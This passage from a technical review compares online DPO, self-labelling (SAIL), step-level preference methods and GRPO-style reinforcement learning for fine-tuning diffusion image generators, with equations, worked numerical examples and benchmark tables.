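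Images made in 10 steps are often poor, and fine-tuning SDXL on only the winning images made the model worse. Its average win rate against the untuned model on Pick-a-Pic prompts was 43%, compared with 74% for online DPO. The same contrast appeared when SDXL was trained on the weaker images in Pick-a-Pic. The 74% is probably too high, because the scorers that ranked the training images were also used to evaluate the results.

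Iterative DPO renews the data in rounds. In the version that *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes for language models, an intermediate checkpoint generates new responses, a judge labels them, and DPO trains on the result. The data become stale during each round, but the next round refreshes them. Rounds suit slow judges such as people, who can label a large batch between training runs. Fully online training needs a judge throughout, which can greatly increase computing and annotation costs (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, 2025). A cheaper compromise is to generate one batch from the policy before training and mix it with existing pairs.

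Developers also have to choose a reference model for each round. When *PrefPI* (2026) tested iterative Diffusion-DPO on a model that generates trajectories, the plain version was unstable. Several changes made it much more stable, including the use of the previous round's policy as the reference. That choice returns the margin to zero at the start of each round, but it removes the tie to the original model. Hu and colleagues, who derive their loss from a game between successive policies, keep both ties by averaging the two models' denoising errors:

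e_ref = γ · e_original + (1 − γ) · e_previous

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore was highest at γ = 0.5, reaching 21.48, compared with 21.29 at γ = 1/9 and 21.26 with the original model alone. Constraining the model loosely to its starting point worked better than constraining it tightly, as was also the case with moving reference models on fixed pairs.

### Choosing a judge

| Judge | Cost of a new label | Errors that enter training |
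|---|---|---|
| People | High, with delays | Scattered mistakes and the annotators' shared tastes |
| Reward model | Low, once trained | The same biases in every batch |
| General vision-language model | Moderate, one run of a large model | Missed details and sensitivity to the instructions |
| The policy's implicit reward | Low, a few extra denoising evaluations | The policy's own mistakes, which training can reinforce |

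People are the most direct source of human preferences, but they are too slow for a loop that needs new labels every few minutes. Labelling video is especially laborious. According to *Reg-DPO* (2025), reliable judgements often require several experts to rate each video on several dimensions. Only 10.9% of the data collected for that paper yielded pairs with a clear difference and a good winner. At that rate, 1,000 useful pairs would require more than 9,000 candidates.

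A reward model can label samples as fast as the policy makes them, but its errors are systematic. If a scorer overrates saturated colours, it does so in every batch, and the policy moves steadily towards them. Pairing best with worst makes this worse, because the top image out of eight is the one the scorer is most likely to have overrated. Hu and colleagues reduce the influence of any single scorer by averaging each image's rank across five of them, though this helps less when the scorers share a bias. The Step-Video-T2V report proposes updating the reward model periodically with new human labels, so that it stays accurate on the videos the policy now makes.

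A general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can compare two images according to written instructions. A developer can change the criterion by rewriting the instructions, without collecting a new dataset or training a new scorer. Developers of language models already use a similar method, in which a second language model chooses between two responses.

### SAIL: a generator that labels its own samples

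A policy trained with DPO already contains an implicit reward, so it can act as its own judge. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, use this to train image generators with few human labels. They begin with 50,000 pairs chosen at random from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, about 6% of the total, and train on them with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. The resulting model then generates eight images for each new prompt and ranks them by

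implicit reward of x ∝ average of [ e_original(x) − e(x) ]

where e is the current policy's denoising error and e_original is the original model's. The average covers 10 random draws of the noise and noise level. Suppose the policy has cut the error on one image from 0.12 to 0.10, and on another from 0.14 to 0.13. The first image has the larger improvement, 0.02 against 0.01, and ranks higher.

The best and worst of the eight images form a new pair. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the updated model labels images for new prompts in the next round. He and colleagues ran three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 10,000, 20,000 and 20,000 prompts, and two rounds on SDXL.

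A model can learn from its own preference labels because the seed labels have taught it to tell better images from worse ones more reliably than it can produce the better ones. Each round turns some of that ability into better generation. If the original model were the reference during training, the policy would already rank every new pair correctly, because it chose the labels by that same comparison. SAIL therefore uses the current policy as the reference, so the margins start at zero and the pairs keep their full initial weight.

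Self-labelling adds no new information about human taste, and a wrong label in one round can lead to more wrong labels in the next. The main safeguard is to mix the original human pairs into every round, one for every four generated pairs. He and colleagues found that without the human pairs, images from different random seeds became alike, and the model grew more confident in its labels as the labels became less accurate.

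The effect on the scores was smaller than this suggests. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore went from 20.89 after the first round to 20.95 after the second with the human pairs, and to 20.86 without them. ImageReward rose from 0.11 to 0.17 with the human pairs and to 0.16 without them. Two rounds are too few to show how far the errors would build up over more rounds.

| Generator | Training | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS v2 |
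|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0 | 20.62 | −0.01 | 26.21 |
| | Diffusion-DPO, seed pairs only | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.07 | 26.38 |
| | SAIL, three rounds | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.23 | 26.75 |
| | Diffusion-DPO, full dataset | about 850,000 | 21.07 | 0.21 | 26.57 |
| SDXL | None | 0 | 22.13 | 0.69 | 26.80 |
| | Diffusion-DPO, seed pairs only | 50,000 | 22.40 | 0.87 | 27.08 |
| | SAIL, two rounds | 50,000 | 22.51 | 0.98 | 27.32 |
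| | Diffusion-DPO, full dataset | about 850,000 | 22.59 | 0.93 | 27.27 |

On both generators, SAIL beat Diffusion-DPO trained on the full dataset on ImageReward and HPS v2, but not on PickScore. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so it is the closest of the three metrics to the labels that SAIL left out. The full dataset therefore probably contains some preferences that self-labelling did not recover. Self-labelling also helped when human labels were plentiful. Two rounds starting from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model trained on the full dataset raised PickScore from 21.07 to 21.27 and ImageReward from 0.21 to 0.43.

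He and colleagues also ran one round with an outside judge, an aesthetic scorer that does not use the prompt. The aesthetic score rose from 5.42 to 5.53, compared with 5.46 under self-labelling, but HPS v2 fell from 26.38 to 26.35, while self-labelling raised it to 26.49. This fairly illustrates how a narrow judge can skew training, though a scorer that uses the prompt would have been a stronger competitor.

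SAIL uses fewer human labels but more computation. Its three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 require generating 400,000 images at 50 denoising steps each, or 20 million steps. Ranking them takes another 8 million evaluations, because both models process 10 noisy versions of every image. This may be worthwhile for a specialised style that no existing scorer covers, but less so for general image quality, where ready-made scorers exist.

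### Preferences over single denoising steps

Online sampling also lets a judge compare unfinished images, so training does not have to apply a finished image's label to every denoising step. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where such a label misleads. For the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog", people preferred the picture with the better layout, although the cat's leg had merged with the dog's body. Applying that label to every step rewards the late steps, which determine the details, for producing the worse details.

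Their method, SPO, starts from one noisy image x_t and samples four candidates for the next, slightly cleaner image. A preference model picks the best and worst, x_w and x_l, and the policy trains on

L_SPO = −E log σ( β · log[ p(x_w | x_t, c) / p_ref(x_w | x_t, c) ] − β · log[ p(x_l | x_t, c) / p_ref(x_l | x_t, c) ] )

Each probability here is for a single denoising step, so the loss doesn't need to approximate the likelihood of the finished image. Because the candidates share a starting point, they differ mainly in detail. SPO then continues from a randomly chosen candidate. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, random choice gave a PickScore of 21.43, while always continuing from the winner or the loser gave a score below 19.4, worse than the untuned model's 20.53.

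Ordinary scorers are not trained to score noisy images. Liang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned PickScore on Pick-a-Pic pairs after adding equal noise to both images, assuming that the preference between them would stay the same. This assumption fails when little of the picture remains, so SPO skips the noisiest quarter of the denoising process. Including that quarter reduced the PickScore to 19.77.

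SPO raised SDXL's PickScore from 21.95 to 23.06, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 22.64. Ten people who compared 300 pairs of images preferred SPO to Diffusion-DPO 58% of the time for visual appeal and 53% overall. Diffusion-DPO scored higher on GenEval, with 59.6% against 55.2% for SPO and 53.4% for the untuned model. This is consistent with SPO's design, since candidates that share a layout can give the policy little information about which objects to include or where to put them.

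Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, argue that final-image labels can misdirect the early steps too. Denoising is partly random, so the value of a noisy image is the average reward over all the pictures it could become:

r_t(c, x_t) = E[ r(c, x_0) | c, x_t ]

A finished picture is only one of many that a noisy image could lead to. Suppose noisy image A leads to pictures that score 6 on average and B to pictures that score 5. If A happens to produce a 4.8 and B a 5.5, B is labelled the better one at every step, including the early ones where A was the better choice. The risk of a wrong label is greatest in the early steps, when most of the randomness is still to come.

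Their other argument concerns the gradient. They analyse D3PO, an earlier method that samples two complete denoising paths and applies the final label to each step. Write x_w and x_l for the next samples on the winning and losing paths, and μ_w and μ_l for the averages that the policy predicted for them. If the network responds similarly to both inputs, the update pushes its prediction in the direction

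( x_w − x_l ) + ( μ_l − μ_w )

The second term, μ_l − μ_w, points towards the loser. For a one-dimensional example, let μ_w = 5, x_w = 5.1, μ_l = 2 and x_l = 2.3. The sum is 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, so the update moves the prediction down, towards the losing path. When both samples come from the same x_t, μ_w and μ_l are equal and only x_w − x_l remains.

Ren and colleagues' method, TailorPO, therefore samples two candidates from a shared noisy image x_t, as SPO does, but it needs no special scorer for noisy images. A diffusion model can predict the finished picture at any step, and TailorPO uses an ordinary scorer on that prediction to estimate the reward r_t. A variant, TailorPO-G, also uses the scorer's gradient to improve the preferred candidate before training on it.

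With an aesthetic scorer as the judge, TailorPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score on animal prompts from 5.79 to 6.66, while D3PO reached 6.46. With PickScore as the judge, plain TailorPO scored 20.34, slightly below D3PO's 20.40, and TailorPO-G scored 20.68. In a separate aesthetic test, ranking the steps gave 6.40, and adding the shared starting point gave 6.69. The shared starting point may account for much of the gain.

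The estimate of r_t is least certain in the early steps that motivated the method. With 12 of 20 denoising steps left, the average error in the aesthetic score was about 5% before training and 13% after training on 40,000 samples. Ren and colleagues correctly reply that DPO needs only the order of the two candidates. But candidates from the same noisy image can differ by less than 5%, so the estimates rank them reliably only if the errors on both are similar. Ren and colleagues did not measure the error at steps 20 and 16, although TailorPO trains on both.

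The noisiest steps seem to be useful if the judge can score them well. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a later method, LPO, whose judge is built from a diffusion model and so was trained on noisy images. LPO uses steps from almost the whole denoising process and discards candidates whose scores are too close. Samples from high noise levels were important to its results, so SPO's poor results at those levels were probably due to a weak judge.

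All these methods need some randomness in each denoising step. The usual deterministic sampler for flow matching would produce identical candidates from a shared x_t, so Liang and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX as models to which SPO does not apply.

### Whether the loop is still simple

Online DPO with a learned judge brings back the reward model and repeated sampling that DPO removed, along with the risk that the policy will exploit the judge's flaws. When Ren and colleagues rewarded small JPEG file sizes, TailorPO and the older methods they tested all produced images with blank backgrounds. SAIL avoids the separate judge, but it still requires sampling, and the policy's own errors affect its labels.

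Training with freshly sampled pairs can take less compute overall. SPO took about 234 GPU-hours on SDXL, including training its judge, compared with 4,800 for Diffusion-DPO. The update also remains simple. The DPO loss uses only the order of two samples, so the scale of the judge's scores does not matter, and a developer can replace a scoring model with a person without changing the loss.

That flexibility is most valuable when the judge can compare images but not score them. When a reward model scores every image, pairing the best of eight with the worst ignores the other six images and the size of the gap between the pair. A developer who has already generated and scored all eight has good reason to consider an update that uses every score.

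## The case for online reinforcement learning with a reward model

Online reinforcement learning can use every score in a group of images. If a scorer rates four images for the same prompt at 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, by amounts that depend on how far each score is from the average.

Scores also make it easier to pursue several goals at once. A preference pair has a single label, so an image that is prettier than the other image but shows the wrong number of objects has to be labelled either the winner or the loser. With separate rewards for beauty and object counts, a developer can credit the image for one and penalise it for the other. Because the training images come from the current policy, the policy can learn to produce better images than those in any stored dataset, as long as the reward still scores its good outputs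 above its bad ones.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) judge in *DanceGRPO* that DPO methods had brought only marginal gains in visual quality. They also report that the reinforcement learning methods of 2023 became unstable on sets of more than about 100 prompts and did not suit the deterministic samplers of newer flow-matching models. Two papers from May 2025 addressed both problems by adapting GRPO, an algorithm developed for language models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a 2026 survey, describes explosive growth in this work since then, with applications to images, video, speech and 3D objects.

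### How Flow-GRPO works

PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) saves memory by replacing that network's prediction with the average reward of a group of outputs drawn for the same prompt. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to flow matching by treating denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the policy receives the prompt, the noise level and the noisy image, and produces a slightly cleaner image. The reward arrives only after the last step.

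The usual sampler is an obstacle because it is deterministic. From a given starting noise it always produces the same image, which leaves little to explore, and its steps have no probabilities that training could raise or lower. Flow-GRPO therefore adds randomness to each step. For a step of length h,

n̂ = x_t + (1 − t) · v̂

x_next = x_t − h · v̂ − h · (g² / 2t) · n̂ + g · √h · z

Here v̂ is the predicted velocity, n̂ is the noise in the image implied by v̂, z is fresh Gaussian noise, and g controls the amount of randomness. The first two terms of the second line are the ordinary deterministic step. The other two remove a little more of the old noise and add fresh noise. For very small steps, the removal and addition balance exactly, so the images at each noise level have the same distribution as with deterministic sampling.

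A numerical example shows the balance. Liu and colleagues set g = 0.7 · √(t / (1 − t)), which is 0.7 at t = 0.5. In a ten-step run, h is 0.1, and the ordinary step would lower the noise from 0.5 to 0.4. The random step removes a further 0.049, leaving 0.351, and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.221. The remaining and fresh noise are independent, so their variances add, and the total is √(0.351² + 0.221²), or about 0.41. This is slightly above 0.40 because the step is so long.

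Each step now has a probability that is easy to compute. The next image follows a Gaussian distribution whose centre m is the non-random part of the step:

log p(x_next | x_t, c) = −‖x_next − m‖² / (2g²h) + constant

Training can use these step probabilities directly, as SPO does, and never needs the likelihood of the finished picture.

### Advantages, clipping and the KL penalty

Flow-GRPO draws 24 images for each prompt and compares each reward R with the rest of the group:

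A_i = ( R_i − mean of R ) / standard deviation of R

A_i is the advantage of image i. If the four images in a group receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the steps that led to the first and last images more likely and the steps that led to the other two less likely. If all four images receive the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, whether the images were all good or all bad.

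A rare success has a large effect. If one image out of 24 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the success has an advantage of about 4.8 and each failure about −0.2. But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the scorer's small errors when the images are almost equally good. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1.

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2025) works out what the update does at a single step. Images that branch off from the same noisy image differ at that step only in the fresh noise z, and the gradient moves the centre of the step in the direction of the average of A · z. Suppose the noise in one dimension was 0.8, −0.5, −0.9 and 0.4, and the advantages A were again +1, −1, −1 and +1. The average is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.65, so the policy shifts its next prediction in the positive direction, the same direction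 in which the noise moved both good images.

GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same advantage, including harmful steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* lists this as one of the approach's severe difficulties. SPO and TailorPO evaluate unfinished images because of the same weakness. A large group of images helps somewhat, because a harmful step that appears in both good and bad images gets advantages that tend to cancel out.

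GRPO usually makes several updates on one batch of images, during which the policy moves away from the version that generated them. The ratio ρ tracks this drift:

ρ = p(x_next | x_t, c) / p_old(x_next | x_t, c)

The full objective is then to maximise, averaged over all images and steps,

min( ρ · A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − d, 1 + d) · A_i ) − β · KL

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − d and 1 + d. If d is 0.2, for example, a step towards a good image stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely, and a step towards a bad image stops once it has become 20% less likely. Xue and colleagues use a much smaller d, 0.0001. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect if the developer generates new images before every update, because ρ is then always 1.

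The last term is the KL penalty. The steps of the policy and the reference model are Gaussian with the same variance, so the penalty has an exact formula:

KL = (h / 2) · ( g(1 − t) / 2t + 1 / g )² · ‖ v̂ − v̂_ref ‖²

It is a weighted squared difference between the two predicted velocities, and it takes one extra evaluation of the reference model per step.

### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, two of which needed no model of human preference. For GenEval, an object detector supplied the reward. An image of three giraffes scored 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 if the prompt specified four, and for prompts about colour or position, images received partial credit for the right number of objects. For legible text, the reward was the share of characters that needed no correction, so a sign that read "HELO" instead of "HELLO" scored 0.8. The third task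 used PickScore, a model of human preference, as the reward.

The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92, and PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31. Researchers developing later methods tried to beat the GenEval result.

The same detector produced the training reward and the test score, and the training and test prompts came from the same templates, so part of the gain could reflect adaptation to the test. When Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, the score still rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for textures fell slightly. Much of the improvement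 carries over to new prompts, but these tests don't show whether training added abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

The KL penalty was important for preserving image quality. On a general set of prompts, the image-quality score DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. The policy reached the same GenEval score either way, though training took longer with the penalty.

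Liu and colleagues also saved computation by generating training images in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times as fast with no loss in the final reward. These images have blurred details and shifted colours, but all the images in a group share these flaws, and the advantages depend only on differences within the group. Using 5 steps brought no consistent further gain.

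Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with other update rules at the same group size. Online DPO, trained on only the best and worst image of each group, came second to GRPO on both GenEval and PickScore, which supports the view that the discarded scores contain useful information. The comparison was not quite even, though, because the model that generated images for online DPO was updated only every 40 steps, whereas GRPO normally samples from the latest policy.

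### DanceGRPO and MixGRPO

DanceGRPO uses much the same random sampler and advantages as Flow-GRPO and extends them to older diffusion models and to video. It starts all the images or videos for a prompt from the same noise, because different starting noise made video training unstable and encouraged the policy to exploit the reward. It trains on only a random 60% of the denoising steps and omits the KL penalty, which made little difference in the paper's experiments.

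They also let several reward models share control. Adding raw scores would favour whichever scorer has the widest range, so DanceGRPO computes a separate advantage for each scorer and adds those:

A_i = A_i(scorer 1) + A_i(scorer 2) + …

If an image is one standard deviation above the group's average for beauty and one below it for faithfulness to the prompt, the two advantages cancel out and the image has no effect on training.

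Adding a second scorer can prevent considerable damage from training on one alone. Xue and colleagues first trained FLUX.1-dev with only HPS v2.1, which scores general preference. The model's HPS score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but its images took on an unnatural, oily look and its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. When they added CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, the HPS score rose only to 0.343, but the GenEval score rose to 0.687. The second scorer partly served the purpose of the KL penalty in Flow-GRPO, which may be why the penalty seemed unnecessary.

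DanceGRPO also outperformed online DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising the HPS score from 0.239 to 0.365, while online DPO reached only 0.241. Online DPO's poor result is surprising because Hu and colleagues obtained clear gains with it on the very similar Stable Diffusion 1.5. The settings may not have suited online DPO, so the size of the gap is weak evidence against the method.

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed for training by making only a few consecutive steps random. All other steps use the deterministic sampler, and since these have no step probabilities, the update skips them. During training, the window of random steps moves from the noisiest part of the sampling process, which determines the layout, towards the cleaner part, which determines the details. Steps after the window can also use a faster solver, but steps before it cannot, because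 the randomness in the window amplifies the solver's errors and spoils the image.

MixGRPO raised FLUX's ImageReward score from 1.088 to 1.629, while DanceGRPO reached 1.436. MixGRPO also cut training time by nearly half, and a version with the faster solver cut it by 71%. Keeping the window fixed on the earliest steps worked almost as well as moving it. Xue and colleagues likewise found that the first 30% of steps mattered most, although training on only those steps did worse than training on all of them.

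*OP-GRPO* (2026) saves computation in another way, by training on images from policies other than the current one and using probability ratios to correct for the difference.

### DiffusionNFT: learning from noised final images

Flow-GRPO and similar methods have to generate images with a random sampler and keep the intermediate images for the update. DiffusionNFT avoids both requirements by training on finished images with new noise added, as in ordinary flow-matching training. It uses the rewards to decide whether to move the model towards or away from each image.

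The method first turns each reward into a number r between 0 and 1:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · clip( (R − mean of R) / Z, −1, 1 )

Z sets the scale. An average image gets r = 0.5, and much better or worse ones get values near 1 or 0. DiffusionNFT then combines the policy's velocity v with v_old, the velocity predicted by the model that generated the images:

v⁺ = (1 − b) · v_old + b · v

v⁻ = (1 + b) · v_old − b · v

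L_NFT = E [ r · ‖ v⁺ − u ‖² + (1 − r) · ‖ v⁻ − u ‖² ]

Here u is the true velocity for the noised image, and b is a constant. The positive velocity v⁺ lies on the same side of v_old as the new prediction, and the negative velocity v⁻ lies on the opposite side. FlowCPO applies the same two combinations to labelled winners and losers.

For a single image, the loss is smallest when

v = v_old + (2r − 1) · (u − v_old) / b

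With b = 1, an image with r = 1 moves the policy to the true velocity, as ordinary fine-tuning would. An image with r = 0 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. At r = 0.5 the optimum is v_old, so a group with equal rewards again produces no change.

No term in this loss is the probability of a denoising step. The update needs only the finished image, its reward and new noise, so it does not matter how the sampler produced the image. Developers can use a fast deterministic solver and discard the intermediate images. Deterministic solvers also gave better results than random ones, especially with PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. (ELBO-based versions of GRPO also work from noised final images, but they use the denoising errors to estimate a likelihood.)

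Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was between 3 and 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in running time on four tasks. It reached a GenEval score of 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. They describe this as a rise from 0.24, which is the untuned model's score without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the same model scores 0.63. DiffusionNFT does not use guidance, which saves an extra network evaluation at every step and probably explains part of the speed-up.

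The images with low rewards are essential. When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative term, the part of the loss that uses them, the rewards collapsed almost at once. Completely fresh data are not always best, at least for this loss. Training was unstable when the latest policy always generated the images, and slow when the model generating them lagged far behind. The best schedule kept that model close to the policy at first and let it lag more later.

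Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards, first on three learned scorers and then on GenEval and text accuracy. They compared it with three Flow-GRPO models, each trained on a single reward.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 1.06 |
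| Flow-GRPO, trained on text accuracy | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT, trained on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 1.49 |

The model trained on five rewards nearly matched the specialists in GenEval and text accuracy, and it beat the PickScore specialist on PickScore. It also had the highest score on ImageReward, which was not one of its five rewards. The model trained on PickScore alone did worse on GenEval than the untuned model. These results are the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can combine goals that conflict when pursued separately. They are weaker evidence about which of the two algorithms is better, because Flow-GRPO was not trained on all five rewards.

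### Qwen-Image-2.0-RL: an industrial example

Research papers usually train only small matrices added to a mid-sized open model. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes reinforcement learning on all the parameters of Qwen-Image-2.0, a commercial model from Alibaba that generates and edits images. This stage follows pre-training and 10,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on carefully selected images (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026).

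The rewards come mostly from vision-language models that the team fine-tuned on human scores. Each model gives probabilities for the marks 1 to 5, and the reward is the expected mark, so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 give 4.4. The team tried both absolute scores and pairwise comparisons and chose absolute scores. For image generation, separate rewards measure faithfulness to the prompt, aesthetic quality and the quality of portraits. An image with missing objects gets a low mark for faithfulness, however good it is otherwise. For editing, one reward measures whether the model followed the instruction, and a separate face-recognition scorer checks whether a person still looks like the same person.

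As in DanceGRPO, the team converts each reward into an advantage within its group and then adds up the advantages, but here it weights them by type of prompt. The portrait reward counts more for portraits, for example, and faithfulness counts more for prompts with a lot of text.

Xu and colleagues also filter the prompts before training. The untuned model generates a group of images for each prompt, and they keep the prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest reward is large enough. This removes prompts whose images get nearly equal rewards, from which the policy would learn little or nothing. These include prompts on which every image fails, so training probably does little for skills that the model lacks completely.

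Classifier-free guidance required a compromise. The technique combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it, and the team tried three ways of using it:

- With guidance in both sampling and the update, training became unstable and the images eventually fell apart.
- With no guidance at all, rewards rose steadily, but the model gradually forgot artistic styles and the faces of well-known people.
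- With guidance in sampling only, training was stable and the model kept this knowledge.

They chose the last option. The guided images are good enough to judge reliably, and the update trains only the prediction made with the prompt, which also saves computation. The second result suggests that DiffusionNFT, which drops guidance altogether, could have caused a similar loss. Its high scores do not rule this out, because none of its benchmarks directly tests for celebrity faces or named styles.

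Training on all 40 denoising steps led the policy to exploit the rewards within a few iterations. Xu and colleagues therefore train on a subset of the steps, mostly at high noise levels, where the layout takes shape. They call the framework GRPO-based, but they generate images with a deterministic solver, which does not provide the step probabilities that Flow-GRPO's update needs. An update like DiffusionNFT's would fit this description better, though the report does not specify the final loss.

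Generation and editing get separate policies, because training for one can make the model worse at the other. The team then merges the two policies by on-policy distillation. A student model, which starts from the untuned model, generates an image by its own denoising path. At each point x_n on that path, training pulls the student's velocity towards that of the teacher for the task in question:

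L_OPD = E Σ_n ‖ v_student(x_n, t_n, c) − v_teacher(x_n, t_n, c) ‖²

The student follows its own path during training, so it learns what to do in the situations its mistakes create. It also gets a target at every step, whereas a reward gives one number for the whole image. The merging stage needs no reward models. The teachers use guidance and the student does not, so the student learns to reproduce the guided result with a single prediction.

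The results include human votes, which most of this literature lacks. In public arenas where users choose between two anonymous images, the trained model's Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193 for generation and from 1256 to 1349 for editing. These gains correspond to expected win rates of about 61% and 63% against the untuned model. On the Qwen team's own benchmark, the overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84, compared with 64.69 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The largest gain was in creative generation.

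It is hard to tell which parts of the pipeline produced these gains. Xu and colleagues compare guidance options, reward types, and distillation versus joint training on both tasks, but they show only sample images, not scores. They do not discuss the method's limitations, report how much computation it used, or include a DPO baseline. Their work is good evidence that online reinforcement learning can improve an already strong commercial model, but it cannot show that a simpler method would have done worse.

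### What it costs

Sampling takes up much of the computation. In each iteration on FLUX, DanceGRPO generates 12 images for each of 32 prompts, with 25 steps per image, or 9,600 network evaluations before the update begins. The update then revisits 60% of those steps, which adds 5,760 evaluations. After 300 iterations, the policy has generated about 115,000 images. Xue and colleagues ran DanceGRPO on 8 H800 GPUs for Stable Diffusion, 32 for flow-based image models and 64 for text-to-video. Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO on 24 A800s.

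Reward models also need hardware. Qwen runs its own on separate servers, and a background process sends them each batch of images so that the training GPUs seldom have to wait, but the servers add to the cost of training. These models were also trained on human scores, so reinforcement learning with a learned reward still requires annotation.

Tuning may be the hardest part of the work to predict. Flow-GRPO learned slowly when its sampler had too little randomness, and training failed when it had too much because the images were so poor that every reward was zero. Researchers also have not settled on a standard recipe. Flow-GRPO relies on a KL penalty that DanceGRPO leaves out. Flow-GRPO uses guidance in both sampling and the update, Qwen uses it only in sampling, and DiffusionNFT uses none. A developer with a new model or a new reward may have to repeat many of these experiments.

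Online reinforcement learning is easiest to justify when a program can check the result, as with object counts or spelling. The reward then takes little compute, needs no annotators, and is usually correct. For general visual appeal, the developer first has to build a reward model or use an existing one, and the policy can learn that model's mistakes.

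## Fixed or fresh data: what direct comparisons show

When developers replace stored preference pairs with online training, they usually change three things at once: the model that generates the images, the judge that rates them, and the loss that updates the policy. A higher score could come from any of the three. Some experiments hold one or two of them fixed, and the best-controlled ones are on language models.

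### Stored and fresh pairs on the same generator

Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on stored data and, separately, on fresh data. The stored data were Pick-a-Pic's human choices between images from other generators. The fresh data came from their online loop, where five automatic scorers judged the images. They ran DPO on the pairs from each dataset and, separately, ordinary fine-tuning on the winners alone. The table shows the percentage of Pick-a-Pic test prompts on which each scorer rated the trained model's image higher than the original model's.

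| Training | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on stored winners | 73.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 73.3 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning on fresh winners | 40.4 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 50.9 |
| DPO on fresh pairs | 77.4 | 82.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 73.4 | 74.8 |

The value of fresh data depends on the loss. Fresh pairs improved DPO's results on all five scorers and raised its average by almost 10 points, while fresh data lowered the average for fine-tuning by about 20 points.

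Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on stored preferred images performs worse than the preference methods because it ignores the rejected images. Their results support this conclusion for DPO on fresh pairs but not for DPO on stored pairs. Fine-tuning scored clearly higher than stored-pair DPO on HPS v2, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, the same on PickScore, and slightly lower on CLIP.

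The likely reason is that stronger generators made most of the Pick-a-Pic images. Suppose Stable Diffusion 1.5's images usually score 4 out of 10, and a stored pair contains a 7 and a 6. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards the 7, but DPO also pushes it away from the 6, which is better than its usual output. A fresh pair from the model itself might contain a 5 and a 3. Pushing away from the 3 corrects one of the model's own faults, while imitating the 5 achieves little, especially as Hu and colleagues generated the fresh images in only 10 denoising steps.

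Hu and colleagues attribute the advantage of fresh pairs for DPO to their closer match to the current model's output. This is plausible, but the source of the labels also changed: people labelled the stored pairs, while the five scorers that graded the results also labelled the fresh ones. DPO on fresh pairs beat DPO on stored pairs by only 4.1 points on PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic's labels, but by 19.3 points on ImageReward, which was not. This suggests that a good part of the gain came from the change of labeller. Relabelling the stored pairs with the five scorers would have shown how much.

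In the same experiments, Hu and colleagues changed the objective while keeping the images and the judge fixed. Their method, Diff.-NPO, measures the policy against a mixture of the original and previous models, and it raised the average from 74.8% to 78.5%.

### One batch of samples or a continuous supply

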